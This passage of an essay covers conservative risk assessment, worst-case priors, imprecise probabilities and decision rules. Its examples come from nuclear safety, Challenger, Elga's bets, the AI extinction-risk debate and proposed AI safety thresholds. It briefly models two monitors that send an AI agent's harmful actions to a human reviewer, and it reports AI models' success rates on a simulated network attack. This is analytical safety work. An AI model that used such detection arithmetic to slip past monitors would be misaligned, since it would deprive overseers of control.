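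### Each question has its own worst case

When a pipe breaks in a reactor, steam raises the pressure in the containment building. An analyst who assumes that cooling removes little heat will calculate a high peak pressure, which is pessimistic about whether the building will hold. But the calculated pressure also reaches the alarm level sooner, so the same assumption is optimistic about how quickly the alarm will start the safety systems. In such cases, the IAEA recommends doing several calculations, each conservative for one result.

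A prior can also be conservative for one quantity but not for another. Suppose that before testing, a reviewer is 90 percent confident that a system's failure rate is at most 0.00001, and the system then passes 100 tests. The prior that gives her the least confidence that the rate is at most 0.001 puts the other 10 percent just above 0.001. With that prior, the expected failure rate after the tests is about 0.0001. Putting the 10 percent at about 0.01 instead gives an expected rate of about 0.0004, the highest that is consistent with her initial judgement.

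| Clean tests | Expected failure rate, using the prior that is worst for confidence in 0.001 | Highest expected failure rate | Where that worst case puts the other 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.000014 | 0.0001 |

With no tests, the borrowed prior understates the expected rate by a factor of about 900. The two columns agree at 1,000 tests only because the worst rate then happens to be about 0.001.

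Zhao and colleagues plotted this mistake in both directions, and each time the result was too optimistic. It has to be, because the worst case is by definition the least favourable answer that any permitted prior can give. In their self-driving example, the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. After 10 million miles without a fatality, her guaranteed confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver is 91 percent. If she used the prior that is worst for the expected fatality rate, she would calculate 96 percent and conclude that she had passed 95 percent. She would actually need 69 million miles to reach that level.

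The worst case also changes as evidence accumulates. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, point out that a failure rate assumed as the worst case before operation is "no longer conservative" after a period of safe operation. Before any tests, the worst case for the reviewer above is that the other 10 percent of her prior lies on a system that always fails, which gives an expected failure rate of 0.1. A single clean test rules that system out. If she keeps the same prior, her expected failure rate drops to 0.00001, but under the prior that is worst after that test, it is 0.026.

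Salako and Muhammad describe this kind of conservatism as "relative, not absolute", because whether a prior is conservative depends on the observations, the justified beliefs, the statistical model and the claim. Checking that a prior is conservative therefore means searching for the worst case again for every figure in the report and whenever new data arrive. Jackson and colleagues similarly note that using one risk model to answer different governance questions can distort the answers.

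### When neither extreme is the worst value

Analysts often look for the worst case by trying the lowest and highest values of an input. This works only if the result moves in one direction as the input rises. In the example with 100 clean tests, the other 10 percent of the prior could lie anywhere between 0.00001 and 1. If it lies at either end, the expected failure rate is about 0.00001. If it lies at 0.01, the expected failure rate is 0.0004, so an analyst who tried only the two ends would underestimate the worst case by a factor of 40.

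The reason is that a system which always fails could not have passed the tests, while a system that almost never fails does little harm. The dangerous system is bad enough to matter but good enough to pass. If its failure rate is q, the probability that it passes 100 tests and then fails the next one is

q(1 − q)¹⁰⁰.

The slope of this expression is (1 − q)⁹⁹ × (1 − 101q), which is positive below q = 1/101 and negative above it.

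Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*, suggest calculating the slope over the whole range of the inputs instead of at one point. If the range of slopes is entirely positive, the highest input is the worst one. If it includes both positive and negative values, the analyst can't be sure which direction is pessimistic and has to search inside the input range as well as at its endpoints.

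Which direction is conservative can also depend on the other inputs. Suppose a developer sends an AI agent's action to a human reviewer only if two automatic monitors disagree about it. If the monitors flag a harmful action independently, with probabilities x and y, the reviewer sees it with probability x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y. Assuming that the first monitor is weak lowers this probability if the second monitor catches less than half of harmful actions, and raises it if the second catches more than half. An analyst who checked the direction with y at 0.3 would therefore get it wrong for a system where y is 0.8.

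Reactor analysts face this problem with automatic control systems. These systems usually reduce the effects of an accident, so assuming they don't work is often conservative. But the IAEA warns that the controls sometimes make an accident worse or delay the protective systems. It tells analysts to investigate those situations starting from the assumption that the controls work fully.

### Pessimistic inputs in an incomplete model

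High values for every input don't guarantee an upper bound if the model leaves out some of the ways harm can happen. Suppose pessimistic inputs make the calculated risk twice the true risk of the modelled scenarios. The result is an upper bound only if the omitted scenarios add no more risk than the true risk of the modelled ones. Jackson and colleagues think many current AI risk models may in effect give lower bounds for this reason. SaferAI's cyber study began with 560 combinations of attacker, target and method, and modelled nine scenarios. If another 90 combinations each carried a tenth of the average risk of those nine, together they would add as much risk as the nine.

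The error can be large. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum describes a British safety case for a facility that was known to have had two fires in ten years. The safety case claimed that fires would not happen again because staff had taken steps to prevent them, and it assumed a rate of one in 10,000 years. The facility's own record suggested one in five years, 2,000 times as often. The Forum objects that there may be other causes of fire that have not yet started one.

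The tsunami defences at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant failed in a similar way. The plant's operator varied the details of a set of assumed earthquakes and took the highest resulting wave, but the set included no earthquake of magnitude 9 off that coast. Along Japan's coasts, the method's design heights still averaged about twice those in the historical record, which looks like a generous margin. For Fukushima, the method gave 5.7 metres in 2002, but the magnitude 9 earthquake in March 2011 produced a wave of about 14 metres. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb likewise predicted a range of yields that allowed only for the reactions in their model.

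Some standard conservative assumptions have an optimistic counterpart that is easy to miss. The IAEA describes two of them.

- Analysts normally assume that operators do nothing for a fixed period after an accident begins. They then assume that the operators act correctly.
- Analysts assume that one component of the safety systems fails, such as one emergency diesel generator. This leaves out a common cause that disables several at once, so the IAEA considers the rule unsuitable for accidents more severe than the plant's design allows for.

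At Fukushima, the tsunami left only one of 13 emergency generators usable. An AI safety case is vulnerable to the same kind of failure if it allows seven days for an emergency shutdown but assumes the shutdown will work.

A simple test is to add a term for the risk from routes outside the model, called the leak, and calculate how large it must be to break the claim that total risk is below the limit. If the model gives a ceiling of B and the limit is T, the total risk is at most B plus the leak, so the claim can fail if the leak exceeds T − B. Suppose a developer's model gives a ceiling of 0.0004 a year and the limit is 0.001. The claim can then fail if the leak exceeds 0.0006 a year, or about once in 1,700 years. Fifty years without such an event would show only that its yearly probability is below about 0.06, a hundred times too high to rule out that leak. Making the modelled inputs less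 pessimistic would barely help, because even a ceiling of zero would leave room for a leak of only 0.001 a year.

A risk estimate can include conservative assumptions and still be too low, because other errors may outweigh them. SaferAI's cyber models ignore safeguards and new defences, which raises the estimated risk, but they rely mostly on a language model's estimates of AI's effect, which may be far too low. The conservative assumptions may not make up for that, so the total can't be treated as an upper bound.

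The other estimate has since been tested on real data. OpenAI's forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave were generally within a factor of five of the rates observed after release. If a developer had therefore multiplied every forecast by five to be conservative, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would still have been about four times too low, because a margin based on typical errors doesn't cover an unusually large one.

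### Finding the assumption that determines the result

An analyst can find out how much each assumption matters by *pinching*. She replaces one uncertain input with a more precise one, leaves everything else alone and recalculates the result. Ferson and Tucker measure the effect as

reduction = 100% × (1 − uncertainty after pinching / uncertainty before).

In one example, an analyst adds two quantities, each known only as a probability box. One is uniform with uncertain end points, and the other is normal with an uncertain mean. If the two are independent, the area between the upper and lower curves for the sum is 2.12. Replacing either box with a single precise distribution reduces that area by about 47 percent. The precise normal distribution has 12 times the variance of the precise uniform one, so variance would be a poor guide to which input deserved more research.

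Ferson and Tucker then drop the assumption of independence, which increases the area to 3.05. Pinching either quantity now reduces the area by about 33 percent, and assuming that the two are independent reduces it by 30.5 percent. An analyst who assumes independence without evidence therefore narrows the answer almost as much as she would by learning the exact distribution of one input.

The reductions don't have to add up to 100 percent, and they depend on how the analyst measures uncertainty. In another example, removing the chance variation from one input reduces the area for the sum by 32 percent and the sum's largest possible variance by about two thirds. For a safety case, the natural measure is the upper end of the probability that the harm exceeds the limit. The software function *sensi_pinching* can measure uncertainty by the range of that probability, the range of a chosen quantile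 or the whole area.

Pinching is a thought experiment, since nobody knows which precise value future research would find. Ferson and Tucker warn that the choice of value is arbitrary and that people with an interest in the result can exploit it, so it is better for someone other than the developer to choose it. Outside checks appear to be rare in AI safety research. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations. With only ten papers and one person classifying them, the study can't give a precise rate.

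Tails need their own test, because an input can be far above average and still far below the extremes. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum gives the radioactivity of 10,000 consignments of waste, in gigabecquerels:

| Average | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Highest so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 29 |

The most radioactive consignment had over 14 times the activity of the 90th percentile, which looks conservative because it is more than six times the average. Whether an accident counts as serious can depend on which value is used. In the Forum's example, a value below the maximum could give a worker a dose of 19 millisieverts, just under a threshold of 20, while the maximum would give 160. One solution is to treat the top 1 percent of consignments as a separate case with its own safety measures. An analyst who knows only a 95th percentile for a loss can similarly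 analyse the top 5 percent separately and vary the tail exponent to see where the conclusion changes.

A margin over past observations does not replace this test. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, NASA had found that hot gas eroded one of the rubber seals in the booster rockets to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, objected that the design allowed for no erosion at all, and that nobody understood what determined its depth. Officials had compared the failure point with the damage seen so far, but safety depended on how much damage could occur on the next flight.

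### When pessimistic assumptions pile up

If an analyst multiplies three inputs that are each ten times too high, the result is 1,000 times too high. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum considers too much conservatism more common than too little in British nuclear safety cases. *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses* (Jamali, 2015) uses lognormal inputs to show that reasonably conservative inputs can make the overall result extremely conservative, faster than experts expect.

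Suppose an analyst multiplies three lognormal inputs, each set at its 95th percentile. If the inputs are independent and equally spread out, the probability that the true product exceeds her result is only about 0.2 percent, not 5 percent. With ten such inputs, it is about one in 10 million. But if all the inputs rise and fall together, the probability is 5 percent however many there are. In AI risk models, a common cause such as general capability may link the inputs, so an analyst needs evidence that they are independent before she removes some of the pessimism because it looks excessive.

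Excessive pessimism can cause problems even when the bound is valid. The Forum describes a facility that installed a radiation interlock to keep workers away from fuel on a ramp. When staff tested it with real fuel, the door still opened because the dose rate was too low to trigger the lock. Elsewhere, designers gave a tank four cooling coils to handle the hottest possible liquid, which was conservative about overheating but not about total risk. The liquid became too cold, so operators shut down two coils. Radioactive liquid could then leak into an unused coil and flow out past the shielding when someone reopened it. Staff found this fault in a later review, before it caused any harm.

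A bound can also hide differences between options. Suppose a defender of the illustrative target can either halve the success probability of the first step or halve all three. If the dependence between the steps is unknown, the highest possible probability that all three succeed is the smallest of the three probabilities, which is 0.05 under either option. If the steps are independent, the probability is 0.0005 under the first option and 0.000125 under the second. Someone who saw only the upper bound would have no reason to pay for the better defence.

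Reporting a best estimate beside the bound would show how conservative the bound is, provided that the estimate is not itself conservative. One British nuclear operator routinely calculated both a worst case and a best estimate of radiation doses, which differed by a factor of about 200. When the operator reviewed its assumptions, it found so many pessimistic ones in the "best estimate" that this figure was conservative enough to serve as the bound.

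*On the use of conservatism in risk assessments* (Aven, 2016) gives the usual argument for conservatism, which is that meeting the limit even with pessimistic values strongly supports the claim that the real risk meets it too. But the paper concludes that analysts should avoid conservatism and use their best judgements, together with sensitivity analyses and an assessment of how strong the underlying knowledge is. This is good advice for ranking options, but it is less convincing for a safety case, which has to show that the risk is below a limit. A best judgement can't show that when the evidence also allows for a risk above the limit.

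The IAEA favours realistic models combined with some conservative inputs, because you can't tell from a conservative calculation how far it is from the plant's real behaviour. The agency also acknowledges that fully realistic analysis isn't always possible, especially for severe accidents with little experimental data. AI risk models have far less data than reactor models, so their best estimates are less trustworthy, and readers need to see both the best estimate and the conservative one.

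### Auditing the illustrative attack

For one attempt at the illustrative attack, the probability of a loss above $1 billion is 0.0000005 if the steps are independent and the losses are lognormal. Without either assumption, it is at most 0.005. The table shows the effects of adding assumptions about the dependence and the tail separately. Each row except the last assumes that losses above $100 million follow a power law with the stated exponent.

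| Tail exponent | Highest probability, dependence unknown | Highest probability, steps independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (same result as the lognormal) | 0.00005 | 0.0000005 |
| 1.5 | 0.00016 | 0.0000016 |
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |
| 0.6 | 0.0013 | 0.000013 |
| No assumption about the tail | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

Each assumption lowers the ceiling by a factor of 100, so they contribute equally to the 10,000-fold gap. Ferson and Tucker's percentages would obscure this, because either assumption alone reduces the ceiling by 99 percent and both together reduce it by 99.99 percent. Whichever assumption is added second therefore looks unimportant.

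Suppose the limit is one in 10,000 per attempt. Either assumption is enough to meet it, but only narrowly. With no assumption about the tail, the limit is not met if success at one step raises the probability of success at the next from 0.10 to more than about 0.14. With unknown dependence, it is not met if the tail exponent is below about 1.7. A reviewer can ask the experts about these two values, which is easier than asking whether the model is conservative.

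The lower figure is also more sensitive to mistakes in the elicited numbers. If each step's success probability is really 0.2, the ceiling with unknown dependence doubles, but the figure assuming independence rises eightfold. If the 95th percentile of the loss is really $200 million, the ceiling doesn't change, because 5 percent of losses still exceed that amount. But the lognormal probability of a loss above $1 billion rises by a factor of 8 to 11, depending on which pair of upper percentiles the analyst fits. Both mistakes together would multiply the lower figure, 0.0000005, by roughly 65 to 90.

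A leak term also matters more for the lower figure. If an analyst uses the 0.0000005 figure to claim that the risk meets a limit of one in a million, an omitted route with a probability of one in two million per attempt is enough to use up the margin. Ruling out a more likely route with 95 percent confidence would take about 6 million attempts without a loss through an omitted route. An analyst who uses the 0.005 figure to claim only that the risk is below 0.01 would need about 600 attempts.

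The ceiling of 0.005 is conservative for the probability that one attempt causes a loss above $1 billion, but not necessarily for other figures. The distribution that produces it could put the top 5 percent of losses just above $1 billion, giving a mean loss of about $100 million per successful attack, whereas the highest possible mean is $550 million if losses can reach $10 billion. Over 100 attempts, the probability of at least one loss above $1 billion could be as high as 0.5. It would be 0.39 if the attempts were independent, but nothing in the evidence justifies that assumption.

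Searching again for the worst case can also lower a bound. After the whole attack failed in all 83 tests, the calculated ceiling on the probability of a loss above $1 billion was 0.0007. That calculation allowed a 5 percent chance that the attack's success probability was 0.1, but such an attack would fail 83 times in a row with a probability of only about one in 6,000. A reviewer who searches directly for the prior that gives the highest expected success probability after these tests will find that it puts the doubtful 10 percent at a success rate of about 0.013. The expected success probability is then at most 0.0015, and multiplying by 0.05 gives a ceiling of about 0.00007. The earlier ceiling was valid but ten times higher than the evidence required.

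## Making decisions with a range of probabilities

For one attempt at the illustrative attack, the probability of a loss above $1 billion was 0.0000005 under two convenient assumptions and anywhere from 0 to 0.005 without them. Suppose a company is deciding whether to deploy an AI system, and deployment would lead to one such attempt. Deployment gains the company 1 unit of value, a loss above $1 billion costs it 1,000 units, and waiting gains and costs nothing. If the probability of the loss is p, the expected value of deployment is

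1 − 1,000p,

so the company breaks even at p = 0.001. At 0.0000005, the expected value is 0.9995 and the company should deploy. With the range, the expected value could be anything from −4 to 1, and the company needs a rule for choosing.

| Rule | What the company compares | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case expected value | The lowest expected value of each option: −4 for deploying, 0 for waiting | Wait |
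| Minimax regret | The most each option could fall short of the other: 4 for deploying, 1 for waiting | Wait |
| Weighted mix | w × worst + (1 − w) × best, which is 1 − 5w for deploying and 0 for waiting | Deploy if w is below 0.2 |
| Maximality | Whether a single other option is better at every p in the range | Either |
| E-admissibility | Whether the option is best for at least one p in the range | Either |

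Maximality and E-admissibility can differ when there are three or more options. Suppose the company could also choose a limited release with a tenth of the benefit and a fifth of the harm. Its expected value would be 0.1 − 200p. At every p, either deploying or waiting is better than the limited release, so E-admissibility rules it out. Maximality allows it because neither alternative is better at every p. Deploying is worse than the limited release at p = 0.005, and waiting is worse at p = 0.

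Iskandar advises choosing the rule before seeing any results. He warns that the worst-case rule, Γ-maximin, can be too cautious when the credal set is broad. He also warns that whoever chooses the weight w must justify it based on the decision at hand. Otherwise, a company that wants to deploy could pick a weight of 0.19.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that no rule for choosing with a range is acceptable, and that a perfectly rational person therefore has a single probability for everything. He imagines someone offering two bets on a claim H, one right after the other.

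| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

The argument has five steps.

1. Suppose a person knows that both bets are coming, cares only about money and will not change her mind about H in between. She must accept at least one bet, because rejecting both leaves her $5 worse off than accepting both, whether or not H is true.
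2. Someone with a single probability for H always does this. She accepts A if the probability is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions.
3. If her probability is a range from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet on its own might be good or bad. A permissive rule, such as E-admissibility, lets her reject A and then reject B.
4. A strict rule could prevent this, for example by telling her to bet as if the probability were 0.45, the middle of her range. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to her. But if her evidence is too vague to justify a probability of exactly 0.45, it is also too vague to justify a price of exactly $45.
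5. A rule could instead link the two choices, so that someone who rejects A must accept B. But B has the same consequences whether or not anyone offered her A first, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

Elga allows that two rational people with the same evidence may assign different probabilities to the same claim, but he denies that either of them may assign it a range of probabilities.

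The best-known reply is that the worst-case rule passes the test. Mahtani (2016) shows the calculation in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*. If the person has accepted A, accepting B guarantees her $5, while rejecting B leaves her with A alone, which has a worst-case value of −$5, so she accepts B. If she has rejected A, accepting B has a worst-case value of −$7.50, so she rejects it and ends with nothing. She can foresee this when she is offered A, so she is choosing between $5 and nothing, and she accepts both bets. Elga had claimed that a rule of this kind fails the test, but he withdrew the claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012).

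This reply doesn't work for permissive rules, because someone who may either accept or reject B can't predict what she will do. Mahtani thinks it also fails for the worst-case rule, because people with imprecise probabilities bet in unstable and unpredictable ways and so can't rely on such forecasts of their own behaviour. Others question the first step. Isaac Levi, one of the philosophers who developed the theory of credal sets, accepted that a rational person may reject both bets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that some imprecise models satisfy a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle.

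The errata also point out that, strangely, the worst-case rule sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information. The painted coin from the discussion of dilation is an example. Before the person sees which claim faces up, her probability of heads is exactly 1/2, so a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails is worth $2.50 to her. Once she looks, her range for heads is 0 to 1, so the bet's worst-case value is −$10 and she turns it down. If she knows that someone will offer her the bet after the toss, she should pay up to $2.50 not to look.

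Even if Elga is right about perfectly rational people, an analyst can still report a range and let each reader settle on a single probability. His bets are more useful as a warning against judging decisions one at a time. Suppose attackers are certain to use either stolen passwords or software flaws against a company, causing $25 million of losses. The company can buy a safeguard against each method, and each costs $10 million. If the probability of stolen passwords could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, a company that judges each safeguard separately by its worst case will buy neither, even though buying both would certainly save it a net $5 million.

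### Who controls the upper limit?

Critics of ranges can fairly say that a wide range may block every decision, or let whoever sets its upper end control the decision. If the company in the example can't rule out any value of p, the worst-case value of deploying is −999. Even under the weighted mix, the company would deploy only if it gave the worst case a weight below 0.001.

A point estimate gives someone the same control, but people who see only the estimate would not know that it rests on assumptions that need defending. An analyst got the figure of 0.0000005 by treating the steps as independent and the losses as lognormal. Either assumption alone would be enough for the company to deploy under the worst-case rule, so the decision depends on whether anyone can defend either one, or a weaker assumption. For example, it would be enough to show that above $100 million the exceedance probability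 falls at least as fast as a power law with an exponent of 0.7.

Waiting isn't always the best choice under the worst-case rule. If a limited release kept 60 percent of the benefit and a tenth of the harm, its expected value would be at least 0.1, and the company should choose it over waiting. Waiting can also be dangerous. If waiting meant keeping an older system for which the probability of the same loss could be as high as 0.01, its worst-case expected value would be −10, and the company should deploy.

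A decision can also be clear despite a wide range of estimates. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the world's losses from cyberattacks. They scale this from existing losses of $500 billion, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that interval, the added harm ranges from about $14 billion to $136 billion, far above their reference level of $1 billion. The tenfold uncertainty about existing losses therefore doesn't affect the conclusion, but most of the other inputs are their own provisional values, so the conclusion is less secure than this range suggests.

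Analysts can limit their discretion by using a fixed formula to derive the range from data. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) do this for machine-learning predictions. They keep every distribution that gives similar past cases at least α times the probability that the best-fitting distribution gives them, then apply the worst-case rule to losses above a threshold. They report that this avoids catastrophic decisions and lowers average performance only a little. But someone still has to choose α. After 1,000 very similar cases without harm, α = 0.05 gives a range of 0 to 0.003 for the probability of harm, and α = 0.5 gives 0 to 0.0007. In the deployment example, α = 0.05 would mean waiting and α = 0.5 would mean deploying.

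### The dispute over extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government needs to justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and that nobody can justify a probability of extinction from AI. In their view, there are no comparable past events from which to calculate a frequency, and there is no reliable theory like the one that lets scientists extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the forecasting tournament where AI experts gave a median of 3 percent, the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 percent.

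Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't show which forecasters to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and gives it, and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1 percent. If the two answer different questions, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first scores better on the logarithmic rule, a standard measure of accuracy. If they answer the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, which is still far more than anyone will ever answer.

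They suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to enter the field. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and instead choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

In a reply on Lawfare, *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) points out that governments already regulate risks they can't quantify precisely, such as those from pandemics and genetic modification. He argues that if a technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, governments should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome. He also thinks people can estimate the probability of extinction by multiplying the probabilities of its components, each of which has precedents: AI already outperforms people in narrow domains,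 existing systems sometimes pursue the wrong goals, and more capable species have driven others to extinction.

The multiplication is the weaker part of this reply. The precedents show that each component is possible, but not how probable it is. If each of three conditional probabilities could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, their product could range from 0.001 to 0.73.

The worst-case argument for regulation doesn't require a precise probability, but it does require a reason to think that regulation has a better worst case. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If either policy could end in extinction, applying the worst-case rule means comparing the upper limits of the two probabilities, and the two sides disagree about those limits. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar problem, as a reader commented below their essay. If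 the risk is too uncertain to support restrictions, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

Reporting bounds on the probability of extinction mostly restates Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. An honest range would run from almost zero to well above 10 percent, so maximality would allow nearly any policy, and the worst-case rule would let whoever set the upper limits determine the choice. A bound answers the objection only if its premises can persuade people who don't trust the forecasters. Finding such premises is more realistic for a narrower question, such as how often a particular system completes a particular attack in tests.

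Narayanan and Kapoor offer a rule for choosing policies with a range of probabilities, although they emphasise the lower end of the range. A government should also check the upper end. If a policy's net benefit changes in proportion to the risk and the policy is worthwhile at both ends, it is worthwhile everywhere in between.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt to it, and recommended policies that make society more resilient. Resilience fits their 2024 advice because it can be worth paying for whether the risk of extinction is high or negligible.

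### Upper and lower limits in rules for AI

A rule that refers to "the probability" of harm doesn't specify which end of a range counts. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and it leaves much of the assessment to the companies that provide or use AI systems. A lower risk class means fewer duties, so *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* warns of "risk hacking", in which companies choose the interpretation that suits them. For example, a company could define the probability of a harm as its observed frequency, collect very little data and report a probability of zero.

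Whether a rule uses the upper or lower limit affects how much companies will test. Suppose a company checks 100 interactions and finds no harm. The observed frequency and the lower limit are both zero, and would still be zero after 10,000 clean checks. The 95 percent upper limit would fall from 0.03 to 0.0003, so only a rule based on the upper limit rewards the company for checking more. The paper itself suggests requiring estimates under several interpretations.

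Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that all leading AI companies would share. The lowest one for cyberattacks uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards if the lower confidence limit on the rate at which its model completed the attack was above zero. Anterola and colleagues chose a confidence limit so that a single lucky run would not trigger this requirement, but the limit they specify is above zero whenever the model succeeds at least once, however many times it tries. A cut-off above zero would solve this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 trials and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, which gives lower limits of 0.03 and 0.26. With a cut-off of 0.05, only Claude Mythos Preview would require stronger safeguards.

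A threshold on the lower limit also places the burden of proof on whoever suspects danger. A model that fails all 10 trials would not reach the threshold, although its true success rate could be as high as about one in four. If the company instead had to show that the upper limit was below 0.05, the model would have to fail 59 times in a row.

For biological weapons, the proposal places the burden on the company. The threshold might be a doubling of the probability of a successful attack at the 90th percentile of simulated results, meaning that at least a tenth of the simulations showed a doubling. The increase would have to come mainly from the stages that now stop most attackers: acquiring, preparing and releasing the agent. Nobody has yet produced the expert estimates this requires, and the authors call the threshold a target specification. Even with those estimates, the 90th percentile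 would depend on the curves used in the simulation and on whether it drew the inputs independently.

Singh and colleagues proved that companies may also be able to game a rule by mixing models unless every mixture of non-compliant results is also non-compliant. They point out that checklists often fail this condition. Suppose a rule requires 80 percent accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 70 percent for the first group and 95 percent for the second, and another model does the reverse. Both fail, but a company that chooses between them at random for each query scores 82.5 percent for both groups. The regulator could ban every result that such mixing can produce, but this would also exclude an honest company whose single model scores 82.5 percent for both groups.

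A limit on the probability of a loss of at least $1 billion doesn't have this weakness, because a mixture of two systems at or over the limit is always at or over it too. The harder problem with such a limit is that tests hardly ever produce a loss that large.

### Which measurement would change the decision

Under the worst-case rule, the company in the deployment example can deploy only if the upper limit falls from 0.005 to below 0.001. The table shows the effect of adding one new finding at a time.

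| New finding | Upper limit on p | Worst-case expected value of deploying |
|---|---|---|
| A more precise median loss | 0.005 | −4 |
| The first step succeeds 5 percent of the time, not 10 | 0.0025 | −1.5 |
| 99.5 percent of losses are below $1 billion | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| After the first step succeeds, the second succeeds 10 percent of the time | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

Only the last two would change the decision. The last may be the easiest to obtain, since testers can observe how often the second step follows the first but can't observe many billion-dollar losses.

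The *value of information* is how much a decision improves, on average, if the decision-maker sees a result before choosing. Iskandar distinguishes two ways to calculate it with a credal set. One applies a single decision rule throughout. Suppose the company follows the worst-case rule and can defend a probability of at least 0.3 that a test of the second step will give the favourable result in the table. After that result, it would deploy with a guaranteed expected value of 0.5, so the test is worth at least 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. But if the company can't rule out that the test has no chance of a favourable result, the guaranteed value of testing is zero. This paralysis is more serious than a decision to wait, because the rule gives the company no reason to learn more.

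The other way is to calculate the value separately for every distribution in the set and report the range. Suppose the company could find out in advance whether the loss would happen. That information would be worth 999p for values of p up to 0.001, and 1 − p for higher values. At the point estimate of 0.0000005, it is worth only 0.0005, so an analyst who relied on that estimate would see almost no reason to do research. At the break-even probability of 0.001, it is worth 0.999, about 2,000 times as much.

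Information is worth most when the options are closely matched, so an analyst who checks only a few extreme scenarios can miss the highest value. Iskandar's main example compares two ways of managing the side effects of chemotherapy, using 12 combinations of the available evidence. The highest value of perfect information under any one combination was £349 per patient, but a mixture of two combinations gave £514. The lowest value was £84, and the analyst's reference distribution gave £329. If research had to be worth at least £250 per patient, the reference distribution would justify it, but the range of £84 to £514 would not settle the decision. The range would settle it if the requirement were £50, which every value exceeds, or £800, which none reaches.

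Iskandar proves that under the worst-case rule, information never has a negative value if the decision-maker can commit to ignoring it. The person with the painted coin would pay not to look because she can't make that commitment. A company can avoid this problem by deciding before a test which results would lead it to deploy.
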